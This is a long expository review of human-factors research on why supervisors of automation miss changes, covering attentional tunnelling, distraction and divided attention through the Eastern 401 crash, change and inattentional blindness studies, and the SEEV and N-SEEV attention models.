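# Attentional tunnelling, distraction and divided attention in the supervision of automation

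## Supervising automation and the ways a change can be missed

An automated system, such as an autopilot or a car that steers itself, usually has a human supervisor who monitors it and must step in when it goes wrong. Supervisors often fail to notice changes, even when the evidence is in plain view. Psychologists explain this in three main ways. The supervisor's attention may stay on one task for too long (attentional tunnelling), something else may draw it away (distraction), or the supervisor may be sharing it among several tasks at once (divided attention). The evidence comes mainly from cockpits, cars, control rooms and robots, and researchers have begun to ask the same questions about people who oversee AI agents.

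### From operator to supervisor

A pilot who flies by hand reads the altimeter, compares the reading with the altitude she wants, moves the controls and reads again. An autopilot takes over this cycle, but the pilot still sets the target, watches, and intervenes if necessary. Engineers call this supervisory control. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, argue that automation changes human work rather than replacing it, and turns people who performed a task into people who supervise one. They quote the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who identified two kinds of task left for the operator of an automated system, monitoring and taking over.

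Monitoring automation is difficult partly because the work can continue without it. A pilot flying by hand has to look at the altimeter. When the autopilot is holding the altitude, the reading is the same at every look, and skipping a look has no consequence unless the autopilot stops holding. Somon and colleagues call the consequences the "out-of-the-loop" phenomenon, in which operators know less about what the system is doing, become less vigilant and rely on it too much (complacency).

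The problem becomes apparent during an off-nominal event, which is one outside normal operation, such as a system failure or an obstacle on the runway. The supervisor then has to notice the change, diagnose it, and respond. The remedy depends on which step fails. A louder alarm, for example, does not help a pilot who heard the alarm but misread the situation. Noticing is the main subject here because theories of attention apply to it most directly and because a supervisor has to notice a change before diagnosing it.

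### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 airliner was approaching Miami from New York with 176 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) uses the flight and voice recorders to reconstruct the last eight minutes almost second by second.

When the crew lowered the landing gear, the green light that confirms the nose gear is down and locked did not come on. They broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades on a moonless night. At 23:36:04 the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer took out the light's lens assembly, and it jammed when he tried to put it back. The captain sent the second officer into the electronics bay under the cockpit to check the gear through an optical sight. A maintenance specialist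 riding in the cockpit later went down to help.

The autopilot had a mode that held altitude and a more basic one that held only the aircraft's attitude, even if the aircraft climbed or descended. A push of 15 or 20 pounds on the control wheel, depending on which of two computers was in use, would switch altitude hold off. The NTSB noted that this could happen without any disconnect warning. One light on the glareshield went out, and an altitude indication disappeared from the two pilots' panels. Investigators concluded from the recorded data that the autopilot was in the basic mode for the last 288 seconds of the flight. How it entered that mode is conjecture, but the captain may have leaned on the wheel as he turned to speak to the second officer.

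At first the aircraft lost only 100 feet, and one of the pilots corrected this after about half a minute. The first of several reductions in power came 160 seconds before impact. The Board thought that the pilots had reduced power on purpose, because the airspeed was a little high, and had trusted the autopilot to keep the altitude. But altitude hold was off, so the aircraft descended when power was reduced.

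At 23:40:38, as the aircraft passed 1,750 feet, a chime sounded in the cockpit for half a second to signal a deviation of 250 feet from the selected altitude. None of the crew commented on it or corrected the descent. An amber light should also have flashed, but according to *Lockheed Model L-1011*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, Eastern had inhibited that light below 2,500 feet. The crew therefore had only the short tone and their instruments to alert them. The descent began gently but steepened. About a minute after the chime the aircraft was near 900 feet, and the vertical speed indicators in the wreckage read roughly 3,000 feet per minute down.

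At 23:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Seven seconds later the aircraft hit the ground. The crash killed ninety-nine people, and two more later died of their injuries. The nose gear had been down and locked, but both bulbs in its indicator light had burned out.

An approach controller in Miami saw an altitude of 900 feet on his radar display, but the equipment was known for false readings that lasted up to three sweeps, and he took this for one of them. He asked the crew how things were coming along and did not mention altitude. The NTSB said that a controller in such a case could detect the deviation, analyse the situation and take timely action, which closely matches the steps of noticing, diagnosing and responding. The controller noticed the reading but misdiagnosed it, so his response was too vague to help. The crew failed at the first step because they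 did not notice the altitude.

### Three explanations of one crash

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the final four minutes. Its wording fits all three explanations: the first officer "became preoccupied" with the jammed light, the captain "divided his attention" between helping him and giving orders, and the gear problem was a "distraction". *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation* (Iani and Wickens, 2004) combines two of them in one sentence, describing the crew as both distracted from controlling the altitude and absorbed by diagnosing the malfunction. Mixing these terms is harmless in ordinary speech, but the three point to different mechanisms, and each would call for different evidence.

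If the problem was tunnelling, the crew stuck with the lens for longer than was sensible, given the possible consequences of neglecting the altitude. They had four minutes, and a look at an altimeter takes a second or so. Evidence of tunnelling would be a long, nearly unbroken spell of attention to one source by somebody who had capacity to spare. Iani and Wickens point out that attention can lock onto a task of only moderate complexity if the task is compelling enough. Making such a task easier would then do little good, but a cue strong enough to draw the person's attention away from it might help.

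Distraction explains a missed change by what drew attention away from supervision. The best evidence for it is timing. Misses should cluster after the distracting event begins, and people who never meet the event should detect the change. A brief interruption can be enough, without prolonged absorption in another task. *Executive Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Applied Attention Theory*, recounts a 1987 crash in Detroit in which pilots interrupted their takeoff preparations to handle a request from air traffic control. They then resumed the checklist past the point where they should have set the flaps, and more than 100 people died.

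When attention is divided, a person misses changes because of the number and difficulty of the tasks they are trying to do in the same period. The captain of Flight 401 was helping with the lens and directing the second officer while remaining responsible for the flight. Performance should get worse as tasks are added or made harder, and improve when any substantial task is removed, not only the most absorbing one. People who appear to do two things at once are sometimes switching quickly between them, and *Executive Control* treats this switching separately from parallel processing. A supervisor who switches can miss a change because it happened while they were attending to the other task.

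The recorders show that in the last five minutes the crew talked to the controller, accepted two new headings and turned the aircraft onto them. This counts against the crudest version of tunnelling, in which they would have shut out everything except the lens. But the controller prompted each change of heading by radio, while the only prompt to check the altimeter was the chime. The investigators also considered a cause unrelated to attention, a brain tumour that might have narrowed the captain's peripheral vision. His family and fellow pilots had seen no sign of it, and the Board ruled it out.

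This evidence does not establish which explanation is right, because distraction, absorption and several competing tasks were all present together, and no one was recording where the pilots looked. The crash helped to bring about crew resource management, which trains crews to share out duties so that one pilot always flies the aircraft. This training should help whichever explanation is right, so it does not distinguish between them either. To separate the three, researchers need experiments that vary one condition at a time.

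### Change blindness and inattentional blindness

Laboratory studies indicate how much people can miss when their attention is elsewhere. They cover two kinds of failure that are easy to confuse.

Change blindness is the failure to notice that something in a scene has changed. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) gave the classic demonstration in *To See or Not to See*. They alternated a photograph with an altered copy, in which an object had vanished, moved or changed colour, and showed a blank grey field for 80 milliseconds between the pictures. Ten observers watched the flicker and pressed a key when they saw what was changing. They took 10.9 seconds on average to spot changes to things that mattered little in the scene, and more than 50 seconds for some pictures. They took 4.7 seconds to spot changes to the main objects, although those changes were somewhat smaller in area. Without the blanks,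 observers needed only 0.9 seconds.

Observers found the changing object much faster when a word on the screen named it beforehand, so the blanks had not made it harder to see. Rensink and colleagues reason that a change normally produces a small motion signal that draws attention to its location, and that the flicker swamps this signal, so the observer has to search the picture piece by piece. Something similar presumably happens to a supervisor who looks away from a panel and back again. If an indicator goes dark in between, the supervisor sees no movement and can notice the change only by remembering how the panel looked before.

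Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a visible, unexpected object or event while attending to something else. Noticing it does not require comparing the scene before and after. In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed 192 observers a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an open umbrella, or a woman in a gorilla suit, walked through the players for five seconds, and 46% of observers did not notice her. Half the videos overlaid separately filmed scenes, which made everyone look semi-transparent and contributed to the misses, but a third of observers missed her even in ordinary footage.

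Two of the detailed results bear on supervision. Observers who had to keep separate counts of bounced and aerial passes missed the event more often (55%) than those who kept a single count (36%), as expected if counting used up attention needed for noticing. This effect was clear only in the semi-transparent videos; with ordinary footage it was too small to distinguish from chance. Observers also noticed the black gorilla more often when they were counting passes by the team in black (58%) than when they were following the team in white (27%).

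Change blindness can occur even when people expect a change. Rensink and colleagues told observers that every trial contained one, and the observers still struggled to find it. Inattentional blindness, by contrast, depends on surprise and largely disappears once people suspect that something extra may appear. Supervisors are exposed to both, since they know that systems fail but rarely expect a failure in the next minute.

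### Measuring a miss

The simplest measure is the miss rate, the share of events that people fail to detect. It is hard to measure for unexpected events because people who have been asked about one surprise will watch for the next, so each participant provides only about one observation and samples are small. Iani and Wickens had 40 pilots, in groups of ten, fly approaches in a simulator. On the last approach, a weather system on the map unexpectedly changed direction. Between zero and eight pilots in each group (0 to 80%) later reported noticing the change, depending on the display and on whether a radio call accompanied the change.

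Asking afterwards has another weakness, because people might see an event and then forget it. Simons and Chabris discuss an earlier experiment that tested this by stopping a video of a woman carrying an umbrella early. Viewers reported her no more often when the video stopped just after she had left (33%) than when it ran to the end (35%), and only 7% mentioned her when it stopped while she was still in the middle of the picture. Forgetting would have to be extraordinarily fast to explain these results. *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) described work that found evidence of some awareness in people who did not knowingly see the object. "Missed" should therefore mean only that the person could not report the event, not that nothing registered. This narrower meaning is probably the one that matters for a supervisor, who has to decide to act.

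A yes-or-no score records whether a person detected an event, but not how long they took to react. Response time measures that delay. The crew of Flight 401 noticed that something was wrong with the altitude, but only 87 seconds after the chime. Whether that counts as a miss or a slow detection depends on the time available. However, response time usually includes diagnosing and responding as well as noticing, so a long delay alone does not show which step was slow.

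Eye tracking is a more direct measure of attention. A camera records where a person looks, for how long and how often. This makes it the natural way to test for tunnelling, which should appear as long looks at one source and few at the others. But where a person looks does not prove what they are attending to. In experiments by Arien Mack and Irvin Rock that Simons and Chabris review, people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer while an unexpected object appeared. About 25% missed the object when they were looking at the cross and the object was slightly to the side, and about 75% missed it when the positions were swapped. Simons writes in *But Did You See the Gorilla?* that some viewers of the basketball video looked straight at the gorilla without seeing it.

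Attention can also move while gaze does not, as when people follow one of two overlapping films while holding their eyes still. Eye tracking is therefore better evidence of what a supervisor cannot have read than of what she took in, since a pilot has to look at the altimeter to read it but may look at it without taking in the reading.

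## Where supervisors look and which events they miss

Eye tracking can show that a pilot went half a minute without looking at the altimeter, but judging whether that was too long requires a standard for how often a good supervisor would look at each instrument. SEEV, a well-known model that the psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed in the early 2000s, provides one. The letters stand for the four factors that, according to the model, determine where people look: salience, effort, expectancy and value. With one addition, the model also predicts how often people will miss an event.

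### The SEEV model

A modeller first divides the supervisor's surroundings into areas of interest, such as the altimeter or the view through the windscreen, and scores each one:

attractiveness = salience − effort + expectancy + value

*Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events* (Gore, Hooey and colleagues, 2010) explains how to choose the scores. Salience is how strongly an event stands out. Effort is how hard it is to move the eyes or head, for example 1 within a display, 2 to a neighbouring display and 3 if another display lies in between. Expectancy depends on how often the area changes (its bandwidth). Value is the priority of a task multiplied by the area's relevance to that task. If an area serves two tasks, the modeller adds the two values. A computer then moves a simulated eye between areas at random, with higher-scoring areas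 more likely to be chosen. If staying put and moving both score 2, the eye moves half the time. After many moves, the modeller can compare the share of time spent on each area with eye-tracking records.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot is examining a faulty lamp. The lamp has an expectancy of 1 and a value of 1, and it takes no effort to look at because her eyes are already on it, so it scores 2. The altimeter has a value of 3 and takes 2 units of effort to reach. If she is flying by hand, the altitude changes constantly, so the altimeter has an expectancy of 2 and scores 3. She will look at it next three times in five. If the autopilot is holding the altitude, she no longer expects it to change. The altimeter's value is still 3, but its expectancy falls to 0 and its score to 1, so she will look at it next one time in three.

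Gore and colleagues argue that only expectancy and value should guide where people look. They call salience and effort "nuisance variables", except where a designer has made the important things conspicuous. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, likewise separates a version of SEEV that describes where people look from one that prescribes where they should. The prescriptive version gives researchers an optimum against which to measure attentional tunnelling. But that optimum is only as good as the priorities somebody assigned, and it also depends on how expectancy and value are combined. Decision theory would multiply them, so a gauge that never changed would deserve no looks, however important it was. Gore and colleagues add them, so an important gauge would still deserve some looks even if it never changed.

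The idea that people look where things change dates back to John Senders's experiments in the 1950s and 1960s. His participants watched a panel of dials with moving pointers and pressed a switch whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Their attention to a dial rose almost linearly with its bandwidth, a measure of how rapidly its pointer fluctuated, and Senders concluded that people learn how often each dial needs a look. In *Expectancy or Salience?*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) suspected that people also notice fast pointers through peripheral vision. They had 33 students watch six dials, and in half the trials they blanked out everything beyond a circle slightly larger than the dial the student was looking at. The students still favoured the faster dials, but much less than when they could see the whole panel. Some of the apparent effect of learned expectancy therefore comes from peripheral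 vision, which helps a supervisor less when displays are far apart or show text that rarely changes.

SEEV fits pilots' scanning well. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) reports that the model accounted for more than 90% of the variance in how pilots divided their time among areas in simulators of small, non-airline aircraft, and for 75% in a simulated Boeing 747.

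### Scanning of autopilot mode indicators

The 747 data come from an experiment on how pilots monitor automation. An airliner's autopilot has many modes, and short text labels on the main flight display show which ones are active. Mumaw (2000), in the Boeing presentation *What's it doing now?*, gave two reasons for concern about these labels. Pilots select modes on a separate panel, so they can do so without looking at the label that confirms the selection. Some modes also change without pilot action.

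Mumaw's team had 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while a camera tracked their eyes. Three times during the flight, the experimenters artificially changed a mode label to test whether the pilot would notice. Pilots watched basic flight information, such as airspeed, far more than the mode labels. They often failed to verify modes they had selected by hand and to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Gaps in their understanding of the automation contributed to these failures. This fits with expectancy, since a pilot who does not know that a mode can change by itself has little reason to check it.

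Gore and colleagues later modelled an automated cockpit with settings close to those that had reproduced the 747 data. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the mode labels a value of 0.1 and a bandwidth of 0.1. They gave the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, a value of 0.6 and a bandwidth of 0.8. The simulated eye spent 6% of its time on the labels and 25% on the attitude indicator. A value of 0.1 may describe how pilots treat the labels, but it is hard to defend as a measure of how much the labels matter, because on Flight 401 the change from altitude hold to a more basic mode allowed the aircraft to descend. Settings that reproduce pilots' habits cannot be used to judge whether those habits are adequate.

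These findings are also limited because pilots can look at something without noticing it, as Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*. In the 747 experiment, an experimenter acted as the second pilot, so the results describe only one person's monitoring. Jarvis (2017) says in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* that most research had this limitation, and that very little had examined crews or the pilot who monitors while the other flies. He therefore recorded the eye movements of Boeing 737 crews.

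### From scanning to a miss rate

N-SEEV, where the N stands for noticing, simulates ordinary scanning of the cockpit and adds an event during the scan, such as a warning light coming on or an aircraft appearing on the runway. The modeller gives the event its own expectancy and value, and the program calculates its salience by comparing pictures of the cockpit before and after the change. An event far from where the simulated eye is pointing is less likely to attract it.

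The eye may be anywhere when the event begins, so the noticing time varies from run to run. Gore and colleagues therefore ran each scenario 1,000 times to obtain a distribution. They counted the event as missed if the eye had not landed on it within 7.5 seconds, or 15 fixations at an assumed rate of two a second.

A simplified calculation illustrates why small differences in scanning matter. Suppose each of the 15 fixations independently lands on the right place with probability p. The chance that all of them land elsewhere is (1 − p)^15. If p is 0.10, the supervisor misses the event about 21% of the time. If p is 0.05, the supervisor looks at the right place every ten seconds on average but still misses the event about 46% of the time. If p is 0.02, the miss rate is about 74%.

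Real fixations are not independent, because where people look next depends on where they are looking now. The calculation also ignores the event's power to attract the eye. In the full model, the area where a wholly unexpected event would appear received 3% of the looking time. The simple formula would give a miss rate of 63% for that area, but N-SEEV predicted 39%, presumably because the event drew some looks once it had begun. Both versions treat an event as noticed once the eye reaches it, although people sometimes look at an event without noticing it. Both also depend heavily on the cut-off. With p at 0.05, allowing 20 fixations instead of 15 lowers the simple miss rate from 46% to 36%.

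The cut-off came from an earlier test. *NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) compared the model with an experiment in which people watched for changes in simulated autopilot mode labels. Across conditions, the model's predictions of noticing time and accuracy correlated above 0.95 with the results. The model fit best with two fixations a second and a cut-off of 7.5 seconds. However, the people in the experiment were expecting changes, which supervisors mostly are not.

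### What pilots miss in simulators

Wickens and colleagues wanted to know how often pilots miss unexpected events, so they searched the aviation literature for experiments in realistic cockpit simulators. They were interested because NextGen, the planned modernisation of US air traffic, would bring new displays and procedures into the cockpit. They found 34 suitable studies, 25 of which reported misses in a form they could classify. The experiment by Iani and Wickens with the shifting weather system is one of them. They had also hoped to use accident reports, but they couldn't calculate a miss rate from these because in nearly all of them the pilots eventually detected the event, as the crew of Flight 401 did seven seconds before impact.

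Most of the studies were too small to show much alone, so the team pooled the results. *Predicting the unpredictable*, a companion paper (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009), gives an example. If pilots missed 1 event out of 5 in one study and 30 out of 50 in another, the pooled miss rate is 31 out of 55, or 56%, which is much closer to the larger study's 60% than to the smaller study's 20%.

Pilots missed 32% of the events overall. According to Hooey and colleagues, every event was clearly visible, so a pilot who expected it and was attending to the right place could have detected it. When an event outside the cockpit, such as an aircraft on the runway, was the first thing to go wrong in the experiment, pilots missed it 50% of the time. Wickens and colleagues call these wholly unexpected events "black swans". After an earlier failure, the miss rate fell to 23%, even though the earlier failure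 might have involved a different system. This drop is known as the first-failure effect, and it suggests that much of the difficulty comes from not considering that anything might go wrong.

The type of display also affected how many events pilots missed. A highway-in-the-sky display draws the planned flight path as a tunnel or road for the pilot to follow. In these studies it was on the instrument panel, and pilots who used it missed 55% of wholly unexpected outside events, compared with 33% for pilots without it. They spent more time looking down, and Wickens and colleagues also attribute the misses to attentional tunnelling, which other experiments with these displays test directly. Pilots also missed more outside events with a head-up display (36%) than without one (27%), even though it projects flight information onto their forward view so that they can keep their eyes up.

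Some misses had more to do with understanding a message than with seeing it. In four studies, air traffic control sent pilots instructions containing errors. Pilots missed 69% of the errors when the instruction came only as text and 38% when it came as both text and speech. With speech alone they missed 33%, though that figure comes from 18 people in a single study. When instructions were possible to carry out but inappropriate, such as turning onto an occupied taxiway, pilots given only text missed 85% of the errors.

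### How far to trust the pooled results

The first-failure effect did not appear for events inside the cockpit. Pilots missed 41% of events on the instrument panel whether or not something had gone wrong earlier. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots know from real flying that instruments fail more often than aircraft stray onto runways, so the first panel failure in a simulator surprises them less. Wickens and colleagues found the result surprising and suspected that other differences between the studies had hidden an effect. This leaves a serious gap in applying the finding to automation, because an autopilot's failures usually show on the panel and the pooled evidence for the first-failure effect comes from events outside the cockpit.

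Even for events outside the cockpit, the miss rates of 0.50 for wholly unexpected first events and 0.23 for later events probably overstate the effect of surprise. More of the studies with wholly unexpected events used the highway display, which itself raises the miss rate. Pilots without that display missed 0.33 of first events, which reduces the difference from 27 percentage points to about 10. This comparison is rough because some flights in the group with later events may also have used the display, but it suggests that the display could account for about 17 of the 27 points.

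The team also used a lenient standard of statistical significance, accepting a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong up to 10% of the time, where 5% is more usual. This doesn't undermine the effects of surprise outside the cockpit and of the highway display, which pass much stricter tests. A greater weakness is that adding up raw counts treats all the pilots as if they had taken part in one large experiment. Pilots in the same study share a simulator, an event and an instructor's briefing, so their results are likely to resemble one another, which makes the pooled figures look more certain than they are.

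The effect of location is the least secure. Wickens and colleagues found that pilots missed events on the panel at a higher rate (0.39) than events outside (0.29). But *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper from the same project, reports the opposite, with 0.55 for outside events and 0.19 for those on the panel. Yet its conclusion describes an advantage for events in the forward view. The discrepancy may be a reporting error or come from comparing different groups of studies. The conference paper's figures for the highway display also differ (0.26 instead of 0.33 for pilots flying without it), but the effect is in the same direction.

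### Testing the model against the misses

Wickens and colleagues then tested whether N-SEEV could reproduce three of these differences. For a wholly unexpected event they set the expectancy to 0, and for a later one to 0.2. To represent the highway display, they raised the value and bandwidth of the instrument that hosts it. Gore and colleagues give the resulting miss rates:

| Comparison | Condition | Predicted | Observed |
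|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise (outside events) | First event | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Surprise (outside events) | Later event | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Highway display (first events, outside) | With display | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Highway display (first events, outside) | Without display | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Location (later events) | Outside | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Location (later events) | On the panel | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The correlation between predicted and observed rates is 0.73, so the predictions account for about half the variance. Every prediction is within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and the model predicts the direction of all three differences correctly. That is respectable for a model using data from such varied experiments. But the correlation rests on only six points, and one of them appears twice because the later outside event is used in two comparisons. Without the repeat, the correlation falls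 to 0.67, which could easily arise by chance with five points.

The test was also not fully independent. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that they had no firm basis for the 7.5-second cut-off except that it fitted both the earlier experiment and the pooled data well. Gore and colleagues had also tried a cut-off of 10 seconds and an expectancy of 0.1 for later events, and kept the settings that fitted better. The conference paper describes the validation as "postdictive", meaning that the team used the model to explain results they already had.

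The model predicts that surprise raises misses by 10 points, but the observed increase was 27. Wickens and colleagues offer two explanations. One is the uneven use of the highway display. Without it, the difference is 10 points, which happens to match the prediction. The other is that experiencing a first failure changes how a person thinks, so going from "this never happens" to "this could happen" is a bigger step than the model's change from 0 to 0.2. The pooled data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

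Wickens and colleagues also applied the model to NextGen procedures that had no miss data yet. In one, pilots would take over from controllers in keeping a safe distance from other aircraft, using a traffic display. The model predicted a miss rate of 0.52 for wholly unexpected outside events, rising to 0.83 if the pilot also had to deal with an engine failure.

The detailed runs by Gore and colleagues show where this rise comes from. The predicted miss rate was 0.50 in light traffic, 0.55 in heavy traffic, and 0.62 when cloud gave pilots little reason to look outside. Adding the need to watch the engine instruments raised it only to 0.64. It jumped to 0.83 when the modellers halved the simulated pilot's field of view to represent the mental work of diagnosing the failure. Hard thinking may well narrow attention this way, but the modellers assumed that it does, and the size of the jump depends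 on that assumption. The prediction is also for a single pilot. If two pilots each missed 83% of events independently, both would miss about 69%. Gore and colleagues caution against this kind of calculation because cockpit procedures give the two pilots different things to watch.

The model also predicted that pilots would miss 60% of indicators that disappeared, compared with 22% of dull changes next to the attitude indicator and 18% of amber or red alerts. On Flight 401, a light going out was one of the few signs that altitude hold had switched off. Gore and colleagues had no simulator data to check the prediction about disappearances, but it agrees with laboratory findings that they are harder to notice than appearances.

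### Later tests of the model

Later work has mostly supported the model's account of where people look. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens (2011), in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, compared a refined version with people's scanning in a realistic cockpit simulator and with the results of an experiment on detecting alerts. The model correctly predicted how misses and response times varied with the alert's distance from the centre of gaze, its similarity in colour to its surroundings, and flicker and movement elsewhere on the display. Steelman and McCarley (2017), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, report good predictions both for people who only supervised a display and for people who also had other tasks.

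SEEV and its descendants, however, have given significantly different results depending on which factors researchers include and how they compute them, according to *Supervisors’ Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy*. A test in changing driving scenes, reported in *SEEV Modeler*, produced fits comparable to earlier ones but also exposed limitations. Effort may not belong in models of experts. Gore and colleagues left it out of N-SEEV as a separate term because the pilots in their simulators did not seem to avoid long eye movements.

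Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021) ran the most informative later test, reported in *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure of Situation Awareness*. They examined whether people who scan as the model prescribes also notice more. In the study, 61 anaesthetists wore eye trackers while putting a mannequin under general anaesthesia. As they inserted the breathing tube, the simulated patient's heart rate fell from 74 to 51 beats a minute, an alarm sounded and one of the operating lights went off. Seconds later, the anaesthetists filled in a questionnaire about what they had noticed.

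During the insertion, the anaesthetists looked at the patient more than 90% of the time and at the monitoring equipment less than 1%, and they generally noticed little of what was happening around them. But those whose scanning over the whole procedure more closely matched the version of SEEV based only on expectancy and value did better on the clinical questions. This links scanning to noticing in individuals, which the comparison of six pooled miss rates could not do. It does not prove that better scanning caused the noticing, since more capable anaesthetists might both scan better and notice more. Seniority does not explain the link, because the scanning of junior and senior doctors fitted the model equally well.

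Other researchers have begun to predict awareness from eye movements without specifying expectancy or value. Qu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on the sequence of fixations and eye movements of people using augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on the real world. The network predicted their awareness of the situation with 83% accuracy, better than the other machine-learning methods the team tried. A system like this might warn that a supervisor has lost track, but SEEV lets a designer estimate, before a display exists, which events people will miss.

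## Attentional tunnelling, or staying on one task too long

A model such as SEEV can prescribe where a supervisor should look, and attentional tunnelling is one way of departing from that prescription. Later papers still quote the definition from Wickens's *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (2005), including *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016). By this definition, a person tunnels when they keep their attention on one channel, hypothesis or goal for "longer than optimal, given the expected cost" of neglecting the others. The consequences of that neglect include missing events elsewhere, ignoring rival explanations and leaving other tasks undone.

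### The definition, clause by clause

A person's attention can be held by a channel, a hypothesis or a goal. A channel is a source of information, such as an altimeter or a camera picture. A hypothesis is an explanation. For example, a technician who has decided that a sensor is faulty may read every gauge on the panel, but look only for signs that she is right. A goal is something a person wants to finish, such as identifying a target. An eye tracker can detect someone staring at one channel, but it may miss someone who is stuck on a hypothesis, because that person may scan the panel normally.

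The definition sets no fixed number of seconds. How long is too long depends on what else might be happening, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose a supervisor is working on a faulty lamp and looks up at another display every T seconds. Each look costs k in lost work. Events on the display arrive at random at a rate λ, and each second of delay in noticing one costs c. An event waits T/2 seconds on average for the next look, so the total cost per second is

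k/T + λcT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2k/(λc)). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a look takes one second from other work, events arrive once in 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours), and each second of delay is as bad as 200 seconds of lost work. The best interval is then 10 seconds. If events were four times rarer, it would only double to 20 seconds, because it grows with the square root of the time between events.

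Real supervisors have to weigh several tasks at once. *Executive Control* describes a model by the researcher Michael Freed with four considerations that should govern switching to another task: how soon that task must start, what would be lost by not doing it, how long it takes, and what would be lost by switching. A four-minute task due in five minutes can wait one minute, so staying with the present task until then is not tunnelling, even if the person looks absorbed.

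A missed event does not prove tunnelling. A supervisor who looks up every 10 seconds, the best interval in the example, will still miss half of all events that last only five seconds, even though she is attending to the right thing. A long stare does not prove tunnelling either. The anaesthetists in the study by Grundgeiger and colleagues hardly looked away from the patient while inserting the breathing tube, but a misplaced tube can kill, so this may have been close to the best use of their eyes for a minute or so. Conversely, a pilot who ignores the altimeter for four minutes has tunnelled even if the aircraft holds its altitude throughout, because the definition is based on the expected harm from neglect, which depends on what might have happened.

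### Stress, target fixation and perseveration

People under stress often attend to fewer things. Easterbrook (1959), in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, reviewed experiments on animals and people and proposed that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues they use, so that they keep using cues central to the task but stop using peripheral ones. This can improve performance if the lost cues were irrelevant, or harm it if they mattered. Attentional tunnelling differs because it is by definition a misallocation of attention, and it can occur without stress, as when a calm engineer cannot leave an interesting fault alone.

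"Peripheral" here means unimportant to the task, not at the edge of vision. *Cognitive tunneling* (1983) describes an experiment that separated the two by putting the main task at the edge of the visual field. High-school volunteers did the task either alone or in front of an evaluating audience. The results partly supported the idea that people under stress can keep up a main task even when it is at the edge of vision. In *The Role of Epistemic Motivation*, Orehek (2009) argues from eight studies that Easterbrook's hypothesis, which psychologists long treated almost as a law, needs serious qualification.

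Target fixation is a narrower problem than attentional tunnelling. The term comes from the training of fighter-bomber pilots in the Second World War, some of whom flew into the targets they were strafing. Motorcyclists can likewise steer towards an obstacle because they are staring at it. The danger comes from the link between gaze and steering, so it can arise even when there is nothing else to notice.

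Perseveration means persisting with a course of action when the situation requires another, and it can happen even when the person has noticed everything. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, describe an earlier flight-simulator experiment in which 2 of 13 pilots deliberately continued a landing they knew was dangerous. A better alarm would not have given these two pilots any new information.

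### Head-up and helmet-mounted displays

Wickens lists four conditions that produce tunnelling: head-up displays, compelling three-dimensional displays, fault management, and complacency about automation. Complacency fits the definition least well, because a complacent supervisor checks the automation too rarely but may not be absorbed in anything else.

A pilot using a head-up display can keep her eyes on the runway but may still not attend to it. McCann, Foyle and Johnston (1993), in *Attentional Limitations with Head-Up Displays*, used a simulated runway approach to test the hypothesis that people cannot attend to the display's symbols and the world behind them at the same time. If that is right, a pilot reading her airspeed could miss an aircraft on the runway even while looking straight at it.

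Wickens and colleagues trace the concern to a 1980 experiment by Fischer, Haines and Price, in which pilots were more likely to miss an aircraft on the runway when they flew with a head-up display. Fischer's team ran no significance tests, but a meta-analysis in 2000 confirmed that the displays made very rare events harder to detect and helped with most other tasks. In pooled simulator data, pilots with the display missed 40% of events and pilots without it missed 28% when something had already gone wrong earlier in the experiment. For wholly unexpected events, they missed 37% with the display and 48% without. This reversal was not statistically significant, and Wickens and colleagues suspect that it reflects the highway-in-the-sky displays in the comparison group. Still, these data do not support the fear that head-up displays make total surprises harder to notice.

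A helmet-mounted display moves with the pilot's head, so the pilot has the further task of aiming it. In *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task*, Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues (2024) had 18 military pilots keep a simulated aircraft level in cloud, using a projected horizon line. In some runs the pilots also had to move their heads to keep a drifting target inside a circle. The circle was either 30 degrees wide, which made aiming almost effortless, or 1.5 degrees wide, which required about the precision needed to aim a weapon.

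Halfway through each two-minute run, the aircraft began a slow, sustained roll. With no aiming task, pilots let it reach 11.4 degrees on average before correcting it, compared with 17.9 degrees with the small circle. Many also pushed the stick the wrong way at least once during this phase: 6 of the 18 without aiming, 11 with the large circle and 14 with the small one.

Van der Burg and colleagues interpret these results as attentional tunnelling, but they fit ordinary divided attention at least as well. The pilots were told to treat the two tasks as equally important. By their own estimates, they gave about 60% of their attention to aiming when the circle was small and slightly under half when it was large, which is not far from an even split. They also reported that the sudden roll drew their attention from aiming back to flying, a shift that a person with tunnelled attention fails to make.

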